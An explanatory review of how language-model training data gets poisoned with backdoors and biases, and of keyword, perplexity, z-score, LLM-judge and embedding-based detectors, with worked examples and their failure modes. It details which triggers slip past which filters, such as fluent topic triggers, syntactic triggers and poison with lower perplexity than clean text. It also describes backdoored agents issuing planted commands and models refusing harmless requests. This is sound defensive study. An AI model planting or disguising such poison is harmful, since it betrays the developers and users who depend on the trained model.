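# Detecting poisoned training data for language models: keyword, structural and combined-score methods and their limits

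## Poisoned training data and what a detector can look for

A large language model learns from text that its developer collects, usually in two stages. In pretraining it learns from a very large body of documents, most of them copied from the web. In fine-tuning it learns from a smaller, chosen dataset, often of prompts paired with the responses the developer would like to see. A record is one item of this data, either a document in pretraining or a prompt with its response in fine-tuning. Data poisoning means planting records at either stage so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not want. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines it more broadly, as any attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data.

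Much poisoning aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain word, phrase or context (the trigger) is present. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor. They continued training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters on a mixture of clean and poisoned records, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model kept writing English when the trigger was absent, even when a similar-looking phrase stood in its place, so someone could use the model for weeks without noticing the backdoor.

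Other poison needs no trigger and shifts the model's behaviour everywhere. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that favoured one company over its rival (one pair was Boeing and Airbus), and the models came to prefer the favoured company. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, an overview of the field, also lists poison that just makes a model perform worse. Data-level detection searches the training data itself for all these kinds of poison, without relying on how the trained model behaves.

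### Where poison gets in

Scraped web pages are the most exposed source of training data, because anyone can publish on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) described two attacks. The first targets datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. An attacker buys an expired domain on the list and changes what it serves. The second targets datasets built from snapshots of sites that the public can edit, such as Wikipedia, where a malicious edit only has to last until the snapshot. Vassilev and colleagues explain a fairly simple defense against the first attack, in which the dataset's publisher issues a cryptographic fingerprint of each page and the downloader checks that the page still matches. This check doesn't catch pages that were already poisoned when the publisher listed them.

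Graf and colleagues estimated how often an attacker could get text into pretraining data by a more ordinary route, the comment section. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped planted text into stored copies of those pages and ran the copies through the steps that developers use to prepare pretraining data. About 72% of the planted comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13% that text aimed at a random page ends up in the training set. This is probably an overestimate, since it assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments. The chance is still not negligible, because 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model that Souly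 and colleagues pretrained.

More importantly for detection, Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the 5.5% pass rate for planted text and the 7.2% rate for pages with their natural comments under the same filters. The ordinary filters discard most pages, but they discard clean and poisoned ones at about the same rate.

People are already trying to poison training data. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported on Poison Fountain, a project that asks website owners to link to pages of deliberately bad text for AI crawlers to collect.

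Developers also use datasets assembled by other people. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, treat such datasets as a supply-chain risk, much like tampered software packages, and warn that a poisoned dataset or model file can lead to a coding agent running an attacker's code.

It is less clear how exposed fine-tuning data is. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations often rely on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for their instruction data, which is hard to vet. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could infiltrate outside contractors, but add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than that of web poisoning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead assume for their experiments that developers curate this data privately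 and that it is usually safe. Both accounts can be true of different developers, since a company that writes its own examples is less exposed than one that downloads them.

### Why search before training

The most obvious reason to detect poison before training is to avoid the cost of a wasted run, which is high for pretraining. Graf and colleagues note that undoing poison from pretraining may mean training the model again from scratch.

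Planted behaviour is also hard to see afterwards. Hu and colleagues pretrained models of three sizes on data that was 0.1% poison, then trained them in three more rounds, using only clean data, to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for its unpoisoned counterpart, and never produced the planted command on ordinary test prompts. A developer who did not know the trigger would therefore have had no reason to worry. With the trigger present, the model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts.

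Later training on clean data can sometimes undo part of the effect of poisoning, but a developer can't count on it. In the German example, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor. Graf and colleagues found that one round of clean fine-tuning left about 40% of the planted preference in their smallest model and under 15% in one about ten times larger. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. Their backdoor survived best in the largest model, where its success rate barely changed between the first clean round (92.0%) and the last. The results may differ because unlearning a mild preference between two companies is different from unlearning a fixed response to a trigger.

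Vassilev and colleagues recommend filtering but concede that finding poisoned data in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

### Where the trace lies

How difficult depends mostly on where the poison leaves its trace.

The easiest case is a trace in a single word or string. Hu and colleagues used one trigger of this sort, a run of unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in ordinary text. Anything that counts rare strings has a fair chance of finding it. Unfortunately for the defender, rarity is optional. Their other trigger was a file path containing a company's name, the sort of thing that turns up on real machines, and it worked far better: 92.7% against 10.5% for the odd punctuation in the largest model. (The comparison is a little unfair, since the path sat in the user's own request and the punctuation in a block of text appended to it.)

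Sometimes every word in a poisoned record is ordinary, and the sign of poisoning is in the record as a whole, as when an English question has a German answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists whole sentences and writing styles among the triggers that researchers have used, and a word list cannot capture a style. In Hu and colleagues' work, the more effective poison was plain technical prose that stated a false rule. A careful reader might well notice the rule, but a program looking for odd formatting would find nothing to flag.

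Poison is even harder to detect when it shows only in a group of records. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, worked with a dataset in which each record asks for the name of a bird and gives one. The names come from Audubon's *Birds of America* of 1838 and have since dropped out of use. A few hundred of these names together point to a period, though one alone means little, and a model that learns from them can start answering unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Such records form an attribute cluster, which is a group whose separate facts or traits jointly fit one person, period or character.

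Poisoning can also leave a trace in the make-up of the whole dataset, such as its domain concentration (the degree to which the dataset, or a group of records in it, keeps to one subject) or its mixture of records. Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each in reply to a user named Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists for users with other names, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They attribute this to the contrast the clean records supply, without which the model does not learn to connect anything with the name. An auditor who trains a test model on the suspect batch alone may therefore find nothing, even though the batch is dangerous when mixed with clean data. However, a different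 model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone did learn to answer in German.

Those lists contain only integers and no German words, so a reader would find little to object to. They lead to the last case, in which some datasets look clean to every reader but still change the model trained on them. The trace may then be visible only in the trained model.

These cases overlap, and one attack can leave traces in several places. Still, which tools might detect an attack depends largely on where its traces are.

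### The tools, and how much the defender knows

A keyword screen checks for listed words, patterns or unusual word frequencies. It takes little enough compute to run over all the training data, and it suits poisoning that leaves traces in individual words.

A structural detector examines how records relate to one another rather than how each one is worded. It checks whether some of them cluster together, lie far from the rest, or all concern one subject. Many such detectors start from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that similar texts lie close together. A detector can therefore compare the meanings of texts by measuring the distances between their embeddings.

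Score aggregation combines the scores of several detectors into one decision. A record that four detectors each score as slightly suspicious may deserve more attention than one that only a single detector flags.

A defender can also score records with an LLM judge, a language model asked to read each record and rate how suspicious it is. The judge can catch a strange rule in fluent prose, which a word list can't, but it costs far more per record.

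How well any of these methods works depends on what the defender already knows. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a basic defender, who looks for poison without knowing the attack or its target, from an oracle defender, who knows both. In the paper's tests, the basic LLM judge first read 1,000 records to identify suspicious themes, then removed the records that matched. The oracle judge received a full description of the attack, with examples. The basic word-frequency screen compared the suspect data with a standard public dataset, while the oracle version used a clean copy of the dataset under attack.

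No real developer has an oracle's knowledge, so the oracle setting is useful mainly for showing where detectors fail. A detector that misses the poison even when given the answer is unlikely to find it without that help. Success in the oracle setting is much weaker evidence that a detector will work for a real developer, so readers need to know which defender achieved a detection rate before they can interpret it.

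### Counting catches and false alarms

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 records, 20 of them poisoned, and a detector flags 64.

| | Poisoned | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned records that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean records that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. More than three-quarters of the flagged records are clean, even though the detector flags most of the poisoned records and few of the clean ones, because only 20 of the 1,000 records are poisoned.

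Most detectors give each record a score and flag those above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more poisoned records but also flags more clean ones, so a true-positive rate is almost meaningless without its false-positive rate. For example, Draganov and colleagues set their basic word-frequency screen to flag 5% of the records in a separate public dataset before they applied it to the poisoned data.

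Filling in such a table requires knowing which records are poisoned. Researchers know because they planted them. The Alan Turing Institute observes that in a real-world dataset, it is hard to say what counts as poisoned and what is merely unusual. Every false alarm that a developer acts on removes a legitimate record, often one of the less typical ones.

The fourth number, the attack success rate, is how often the trained model shows the planted behaviour when someone tests for it. In the German example, it is the share of texts with the trigger in which the model switches language. Recall alone is not enough to tell whether the five missed records in the table could plant the behaviour, so Draganov and colleagues also trained models on the filtered data and measured how far the attack success rate fell. As a control, they deleted 10% of the records at random, since a filter should at least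 do better than random deletion.

Attack success rates from different experiments are rarely directly comparable. Draganov and colleagues planted a fondness for a country, a religion or a politician, and tested for it with 50 variants of a question about the model's favourite. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the planted command appeared at least once in 32 tries, reasoning that an attacker needs only one. A single try would have given a lower success rate.

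## Keyword lists, rare words and perplexity

People first wrote keyword screens to clean web text, not to detect poisoned data. A word list contains words that disqualify a document. A regular expression matches patterns instead, so one line can catch variant spellings of a word or any string of sixteen digits. Anyone can read the list to see why a document was removed.

### Word lists

The makers of C4, a large public collection of English web pages, removed every document that contained any word on a list of "bad" words. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list was first made to keep those words out of a search engine's autocompletions. It includes "sex", so the filter would remove a page on sex discrimination law as well as pornography.

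Harmless text about a subject uses much the same words as text that a developer wants to avoid. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples from a standard collection of English sentences. One recounts that a man called a woman a "terrorist" when they first met, and another is about whether gays and lesbians lack political power. A keyword list that includes "terrorist" and "gays" would delete both. Keyword lists also risk removing text that contains words a group uses about itself, so *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* examines whether the C4 list removed a larger share of documents that mention minority identities or use non-white dialects of English than of other documents.

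Corpus builders deal with these false positives in different ways. The word list for *Fietje* (2024), a Dutch language model, deliberately includes ambiguous words such as "zak", which is an insult but also the ordinary word for a bag. Fietje's developer could tolerate losing good documents because the project was further training of an existing model, but planned to add a classifier or a perplexity measure later. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a block list of websites where too many pages contain listed expressions. Its compilers set the threshold by hand, favored recall over precision, and accepted that many harmless sites would be blocked. *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, labels suspect sites and lets users decide whether to remove them, mainly because the public blocklist used for labeling has false positives.

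More basically, a word list contains only what its writer thought of, so it misses triggers that an attacker has just invented. Patterns for dangerous content do a little better, but they also match legitimate text. For example, a search for commands that download and run a program would return thousands of installation guides.

### Comparing word counts

A statistical screen needs no keyword list, because it looks for words that are more common in the suspect dataset than expected. The usual measure is a word's share of all words in the suspect dataset divided by its share in a reference dataset that the defender trusts. Draganov and colleagues computed this ratio for every word, adding one to the reference count to avoid dividing by zero when a word was missing from the reference. They then removed every record containing a word whose ratio exceeded a threshold.

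Suppose both datasets hold a million words. A trigger that occurs 50 times in the suspect data and never in the reference gets a ratio of 50 ÷ (0 + 1) = 50. The word "the", which occurs about 50,000 times in each, gets a ratio of about 1. But if the suspect dataset contains many questions about home loans, "mortgage" might occur 300 times in it and 3 times in the reference, so this harmless technical term would get a higher ratio than the trigger, 300 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75.

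The filter works very well when the trigger is an invented word. Draganov and colleagues tested it on records from a public backdoor benchmark in which the trigger is "BadMagick". Even its basic version flagged all the poisoned records and none of the clean ones. The same filter flagged 3.6% of the records in their own clean dataset.

The oracle version, which uses knowledge of the attack, caught every poisoned record in a dataset that gives a model the persona of Hitler, but none in a dataset built around Israeli dishes. Knowledge of the attack therefore helps only if the attack disturbs the word counts.

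The filter raises false alarms when the two datasets differ in ways unrelated to poison. Draganov and colleagues ran the basic filter on their own, subtler attack. It flagged at most about 5% of the poisoned records, and many of its flags fell on code formatting. The flagged records included a loop that prints "Hello World", a one-line database query and a list of three books by J. K. Rowling. A defender who picks a reference with more code would get fewer of these flags, but could still get false alarms on other kinds of text that the reference lacks.

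### Removing one word at a time

Unlike word counts, perplexity takes context into account. It measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, using the probability the model assigns to each word based on the words before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word was, on average, equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used this to find words that do not belong in a sentence. Their method first computes the perplexity of the whole sentence, p₀, with GPT-2, a small early language model. It then removes the words one at a time and computes the perplexity pᵢ of the sentence without word i. The suspicion score of the word is

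fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

A large positive score means the sentence reads much more naturally without the word. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", removing "cf" makes the sentence fluent again, while removing "really" changes little. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold.

Qi and colleagues designed the method mainly for a model already in service, to remove triggers from what users type. On film reviews with a rare word inserted as the trigger, it found 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it deleted from poisoned reviews were triggers. It deleted an average of 0.63 words from each clean review, most of them rare. In one poisoned review, it deleted the ordinary word "screen" along with the trigger "mn". These mistakes did little harm, and across all the attacks and datasets, accuracy on clean text fell by only about one percentage point. The attack succeeded every time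 the trigger remained, but only 18% of the time when the method deleted it.

The same procedure can clean training data. The researchers tested this with BERT, an older language model that they trained to classify the reviews. Cleaning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to about 13% when the trigger was a rare word, and from 93% to about 17% when it was a common word. The procedure has an advantage over counting for common words, which barely change the frequency ratio but still look out of place when inserted into a sentence at random.

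When the trigger was a whole inserted sentence, however, the success rate only fell from 100% to 97%. ONION deletes single words, and Qi and colleagues explain that the remaining words of the sentence were enough to serve as a trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that ONION left the attack success rate at 94% or higher on all four datasets, even for rare words. This is most likely because they inserted several rare words into each record, so the backdoor still worked if ONION missed one of them. Qi and colleagues had inserted only one rare word into each review.

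A defender can avoid the problem of leftovers by discarding the whole record. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns ONION into a detector that flags a record if deleting any one word changes the perplexity a lot. This also discards clean records that contain unusual words, because a small language model trained mostly on standard English assigns low probability to names, technical terms and dialect spellings. The method also needs a lot of computation. A text of 1,000 words takes 1,001 perplexity calculations, which is manageable for a fine-tuning dataset but seems impractical for a pretraining corpus.

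### Words that predict the answer too well

He et al. looked instead for the link between the trigger and a certain output. A backdoor works because the model learns this link, so the data must contain it, and it will usually be stronger than any natural link. They tested for it in classification datasets, where every record has a label such as "positive" or "negative".

Their score compares how often a word appears with a label to how often it would by chance:

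z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here n is the number of records that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those records that have the label, and p is the label's share of the whole dataset. If a word appears in 60 records, all of them negative, and half the records in the dataset are negative, then p̂ = 1 and p = 0.5, so z = 0.5 / √(0.25/60), or about 7.7. If only 36 of the 60 were negative, z would be about 1.5, which is not unusual.

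For a word that always appears with one of two equally common labels, the formula reduces to z = √n. A word that occurs in 6 records, all with the same label, therefore scores only 2.4. This low score is appropriate because a large vocabulary contains many rare words that appear with only one label by chance. But a trigger's score also depends on the number of poisoned records, so a trigger in very few records can be hard to distinguish from those words.

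Words that aren't triggers can have high scores too, since "terrible" really does predict a negative review. He et al. therefore flagged only extreme outliers, words whose z-scores lay about 18 standard deviations from the mean z-score of all words (which isn't the same as z = 18). They then discarded every record that contained a flagged word and had the suspicious label.

With 20% of the training data poisoned, the test detected every record with inserted rare words in all four datasets and flagged at most 3.6% of the clean ones. It also detected every record with an inserted sentence, but in the film reviews it flagged 24.6% of the clean records. This is probably because the inserted sentence was made of ordinary words that also appear in clean reviews.

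The hardest attack to detect used a sentence structure as its trigger instead of a word, and the attacker paraphrased the poisoned records into that structure. The word test still caught about 99% of these records in three datasets, presumably because the structure brings certain words with it. In the fourth, a set of news stories, it missed 26%. He and colleagues then added a second test that computes z-scores for grammatical patterns instead of words. Together, the two tests missed only 7% of the poisoned records, but they also flagged 32% of the clean ones. When tested, a model trained on the remaining records still gave the attacker's label 99.5% of the time, because poison in about 2% of the training data was enough to plant the backdoor.

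Results at lower poisoning rates were mixed. When 1% of the film reviews were poisoned with the sentence structure, the word test missed 17% of the poisoned reviews and flagged 19% of the clean ones. The attack still succeeded 38% of the time, though some of this is ordinary error, since an unpoisoned model gave the attacker's label on 17% of the same test records. On a question-and-answer dataset with the same poisoning rate, the test missed only 0.4% of the poisoned records.

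The z-score needs labels, and most training data for language models has none. A defender can create them, for instance by marking whether each response is a refusal, but the test will find the trigger only if the defender has guessed what the attacker wanted the model to do. For the backdoor of Souly and colleagues, which switched a model from English to German, labelling records by whether they change language would probably expose the trigger quickly, but labelling them by length or politeness would not.

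### Asking a language model to read the data

Unlike the screens above, which work on spelling, counts and fluency, an LLM judge can respond to meaning. On the "BadMagick" records, the basic judge of Draganov and colleagues caught 100% of the poison, as the word filter did, but it also flagged 6% of the clean records, while the word filter flagged none. Some of those flagged records lacked the trigger but still showed bad behavior, so a developer might have wanted to remove them anyway. On a fully clean dataset, the judge flagged 7.8% of records.

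For an invented word, the judge gets the same result as the word filter, but more slowly and less precisely. It is worth using on data like the Israeli dishes, where the oracle judge flagged all the poisoned records with no false alarms and the oracle word filter flagged none of them.

Without the oracle's description of the attack, the judge tends to flag whatever looks dangerous. When the poison was elsewhere in the data, the basic judge flagged a randomly generated password, a reply that gave the first four digits of a card number, and a made-up headline about an actor's death. Word lists have the same problem, but with words instead of subjects.

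The basic judge also depends on luck, because it takes its themes from a random sample of 1,000 records. If 250 of a million documents are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains any of them is about 22%. If it contains none, the judge has no poison-related theme to filter by. A defender could skip the sample and ask the judge to flag anything suspicious in each record, but would then get more of the general-purpose flags.

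### Triggers that are not odd words

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization*, describe a backdoor as a memorised element of text, which can be a word, a phrase, a sentence structure or a style. They find that the model memorises an element more strongly the more often it recurs in the training data. Defenders can in principle count anything that recurs, but it is hard to know which elements to count.

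Triggers are harder to detect when they are ordinary words. *BITE* (2022) describes an attack that uses the z-score to choose such triggers. A rarity filter is unlikely to catch common words, and ONION is unlikely to catch them if the attacker places them naturally. The z-score should still detect the triggers' correlation with the label, but a defender would then have to distinguish it from the legitimate correlations that common words have.

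Syntactic triggers are even harder to detect with perplexity. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) notes that ONION does poorly against them because removing any single word does not make the text more fluent. He et al. could count grammatical patterns because they knew that such attacks existed. They did not test writing-style triggers, and they expect defenders to need new features as new attacks appear.

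A trigger can also be a topic. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies poisoned data that an attacker offers to developers as a way to raise their scores on a benchmark, a standard test of model ability. In one attack, the trigger was any text about AI, and the model learned to label the sentiment of such text as negative. Another made the model refuse harmless requests for help with topics such as preventing self-harm. In a third, the trigger was a change in how multiple-choice answer options were formatted. With 2% to 10% of the data poisoned, the attacks succeeded in 82% to 100% of tests across two models.

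Having a language model rewrite every record removes the triggers that a keyword screen could have found anyway and leaves most of the ones the screen would miss. When Wu and colleagues tested this with three models, rewriting deleted every rare-word trigger and nearly every invisible character. The answer format survived in all the records, and the AI subject survived in more than 99% of them, since a faithful paraphrase has to keep the subject. Models trained on the rewritten data still showed the planted behavior in over 99% of tests.

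### When poison reads better than clean text

Some poison is so crude that an ordinary quality filter can catch it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned a dataset so that its owner could check whether someone had trained a model on it. They used a computer search to find word fragments that would teach the model a secret response without containing it, and the result was gibberish. Less than 0.005% of the training text was enough to teach the response. But a standard quality classifier, of the kind developers already run on web text, rated every poisoned sample as low quality.

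This result is encouraging only against careless attackers, because Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the samples. They also do not report how much clean text the classifier would reject. They suggest a perplexity filter too, and measured an average perplexity of 8.6 for the poison, but a defender can learn very little from this without a figure for clean text.

Quality and perplexity filters assume that poisoned text is stranger than clean text. Wu and colleagues tested this assumption by using GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of equal numbers of poisoned and clean inputs, treating high perplexity as suspicious.

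| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught at a false-positive rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| Harmless requests | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

In all three datasets the poisoned text was less surprising than the clean text, so the filter removed clean records and kept the poisoned ones. Deleting 5% of all records at random would have done better, since it would have removed about 5% of the poisoned ones.

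AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned record gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that guesses has 0.5. A value near 0 means that the detector ranks the records almost perfectly in the wrong order. If the defender flags low scores instead of high ones, an AUROC of 0.084 becomes 0.916, and 0.098 becomes 0.902. For the multiple-choice questions, the AUROC would only rise from 0.414 to 0.586, which is not much better than chance.

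Wu and colleagues point out that filtering in the opposite direction may help, but a defender has to choose the direction before knowing which records are poisoned. An inserted rare word raises perplexity and a fluent subject trigger may lower it, so a filter that suits one attack will leave the other's poisoned records in the data. A defender could flag both ends of the scale, but would have to split the same allowance of false positives between them. Mistakes at the low end are also especially harmful, since much of the clear, well-written text that a developer most wants to keep is there.

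The reversed filter may also be detecting the subject of the text rather than the poisoning. Real tweets are messy, which is why the clean ones have a median perplexity of 233, and text about AI may be tidier than the average tweet. If so, a filter that flags low perplexity would also delete clean text about AI.

Filtering for high loss also failed. Loss measures how improbable a response is under a model, and the filter assumes that wrong responses have higher loss than right ones. Wu and colleagues measured it with a model that had already made two passes through the poisoned data. By then the model had learned the backdoor, which is a simple, easily learned rule, so the poisoned responses had lower loss than the clean ones. The AUROC was 0.029 for the multiple-choice questions and 0.000 for the other two datasets.

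Reversing those scores would separate the poisoned records from the clean ones almost perfectly. But a defender would first have to train a model on the suspect data and then know to distrust the records that the model predicts most easily. Many clean records are also easy to predict, such as duplicates, short factual answers and standard refusals. A reversed filter could wrongly flag more clean records in a dataset that has more of these than Wu and colleagues' dataset does.

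## Outliers and clusters among text embeddings

A defender can compare records with each other even when the poisoned text is as fluent as clean text. The best-known structural detectors come from research on image classifiers. In that setting, an attacker might put a small mark on pictures of planes and label them as birds, so that the model learns to classify any marked picture as a bird.

These detectors work on activations, the numbers that a layer of a neural network computes for each input. Activations from a late layer represent the input much as an embedding does, but they come from a network already trained on the suspect data. If that data contains a backdoor, the network has learned the trigger and its activations reflect it.

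### Activation clustering

The network gives the marked plane and a real bird the same label for different reasons. It uses the bird's features to label the bird, and the plane's features together with the mark to label the plane. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues look for this difference in the activations.

The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, runs every training record through it and saves the activations of the last hidden layer. The defender then sorts the records by label and compresses each record's activations to ten numbers, because distances mean little in thousands of dimensions. The k-means algorithm splits each class into two groups, with each record in the group whose centre is nearest. If the class contains poison, most of it should be in the smaller group.

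On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, this method separated clean from poisoned images with 99.97% accuracy. Chen and colleagues also tested it on film reviews. They added a fixed signature to some positive reviews and labelled them negative, so that these made up 10% of the negative class. The method separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error.

K-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender still has to decide whether the smaller group is poisoned. The simplest test is its size. Clean classes usually split about evenly, but some split 70/30, and one poisoned class of traffic signs split 71/29. A second test is the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are. Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33, so these ranges overlap too. The most reliable test was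 to train a new model without the suspect group and have it label that group. The model gave clean records the label they already had, but gave most poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. This test requires another training run for each suspect group.

Defenders still use the simple version. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) takes the smaller group in each class as suspect and adds whatever spectral signatures flag.

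### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start from the same activations but give each record a score instead of splitting the class. For each class, the defender subtracts the average activation from every record's activations, which centres the data on zero. The defender then finds v, the direction in which the centred records vary most, and scores record i by its squared projection onto that direction:

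τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

Here rᵢ is the record's activations and r̄ is the class average. The defender removes the highest-scoring records, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned records, and retrains the model.

Suppose a class has eight clean records and two poisoned ones, and each record's activations are two numbers. The average of all ten is (3, 3).

| Records | Position | After centring | Score |
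|---|---|---|---|
| 4 clean | two each at (1, 2) and (1, 4) | (−2, −1) and (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 4 clean | two each at (3, 2) and (3, 4) | (0, −1) and (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 poisoned | both at (7, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The variance is 4.8 horizontally and 0.8 vertically, so v is the horizontal direction and the score is the square of the first centred coordinate. A defender who expects two poisoned records removes three records, both of the poisoned ones and one clean one. Activation clustering also works here, because k-means puts the two poisoned records in their own group.

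If the poisoned records stay in place but the clean records' second coordinates become 0 and 6 instead of 2 and 4, the vertical variance rises to 7.2 and v becomes the vertical direction. Every clean record now scores 9 and every poisoned one scores 0, so the defender removes three clean records and keeps all the poison. The best split into two groups also separates top from bottom, and the smaller group is four clean records. Both methods fail because the clean data now varies more in a direction unrelated to the poison.

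Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups reliably if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the μs are the average activations of the two groups, σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. With 10% poison, the averages have to lie at least 7.7σ apart. With 1% they have to lie 24.5σ apart. This is a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. The first toy case falls slightly short of it, with a gap of 5σ where the formula asks for 5.5σ, and the method still works.

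The filter worked well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 in each of ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, and the filter often removed all of them. In one of the worst cases it left 57 of 250, but the retrained model then gave the attacker's label to only 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without poison. The filter still found marked cars when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one "pets" class and hid the cars there.

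Results on other image attacks were much worse. *PiDAn* (2022) reports that removing the highest-scoring 15% of images caught less than half of the poison in one image collection and less than 30% in another. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images had no visible trigger and had plausible labels. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned. The filter could flag 135, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images.

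### SPECTRE and isolation forest

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) designed *SPECTRE* to fix the weakness shown in the stretched toy case. It first estimates the average and spread of the clean records, using statistics that a small share of outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the data so that the clean records vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the stretched case, this means dividing the vertical coordinate by 3, which restores the first toy case, so the poison stands out again.

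SPECTRE's score also combines several directions instead of only the top one, because some attacks spread their traces over several. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures failed when about 64 to 256 poisoned images were mixed with 5,000 clean ones. In that range, 125 poisoned images were enough for the backdoor to work 63% of the time. SPECTRE removed the backdoor across the range.

The clean spread is difficult to estimate. The activations had 4,096 dimensions and each class had only about 5,000 images, far too few for a direct estimate, so the researchers had to compress the data first. The method could fail completely if they chose the wrong amount of compression. Later tests gave mixed results. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found SPECTRE unreliable against the paper's own attack, including on CIFAR-10.

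Isolation forest is a general outlier detector that needs no labels. It repeatedly picks a random dimension and cuts the data at a random value until each record is alone. It does this many times and averages the number of cuts each record needs. A record far from all others usually needs few cuts, so a low average marks an outlier. Poisoned records that lie close together are harder to find this way, because it takes many cuts to separate them from each other.

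### What changes with text

All of these methods assume that poisoned data lies apart from clean data. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) identifies this assumption as the shared weakness of such defences, since a stronger attack can break it. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also need class labels, and the last two need a rough estimate of the poisoned share to decide how many records to remove.

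Without labels, a defender can treat a whole free-text dataset as one class. The greatest variation will then probably be between code and prose, or between two languages, as in the stretched toy case but on a larger scale. Grouping the records by subject first may help.

The poisoned share is also unknown and can be tiny. If 250 out of a million documents are poisoned, the guarantee of Tran and colleagues requires a gap of about 155σ. The method might work with a smaller gap, but the guarantee would not apply.

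The embeddings can come from a network trained on the suspect data or from a ready-made embedding model. Training a network is practical for a small fine-tuning dataset, but for pretraining it means doing the run that the defender wanted to avoid. A ready-made model takes much less compute, but nothing in its training has made it sensitive to this particular trigger. The image experiments suggest that this matters a lot. Spectral signatures did not work on raw pixels, and when Chen and colleagues clustered raw pixels instead of activations, accuracy on the digits fell to 58.6%. Text embeddings capture more meaning than pixels do, so the comparison isn't exact.

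Even activations from the poisoned model may not be enough to detect poisoned data. *You Autocomplete Me* (2020) describes poisoned training data that led two code-completion models to suggest insecure settings. Its tests gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, access to the attacker's own files.

| Model | Method | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Activation clustering | 41.2–81.0% | 73.0–92.3% |
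| GPT-2 | Spectral signatures | 48.8–89.8% | 43.0–82.7% |
| Pythia | Activation clustering | 33.6–87.5% | 99.7–100% |
| Pythia | Spectral signatures | 17.8–54.8% | 39.0–100% |

The ranges cover four attacks on each model. In all four attacks on GPT-2, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones. The best result in the table caught every poisoned file, but a developer would also have had to throw away 17.8% of the clean files.

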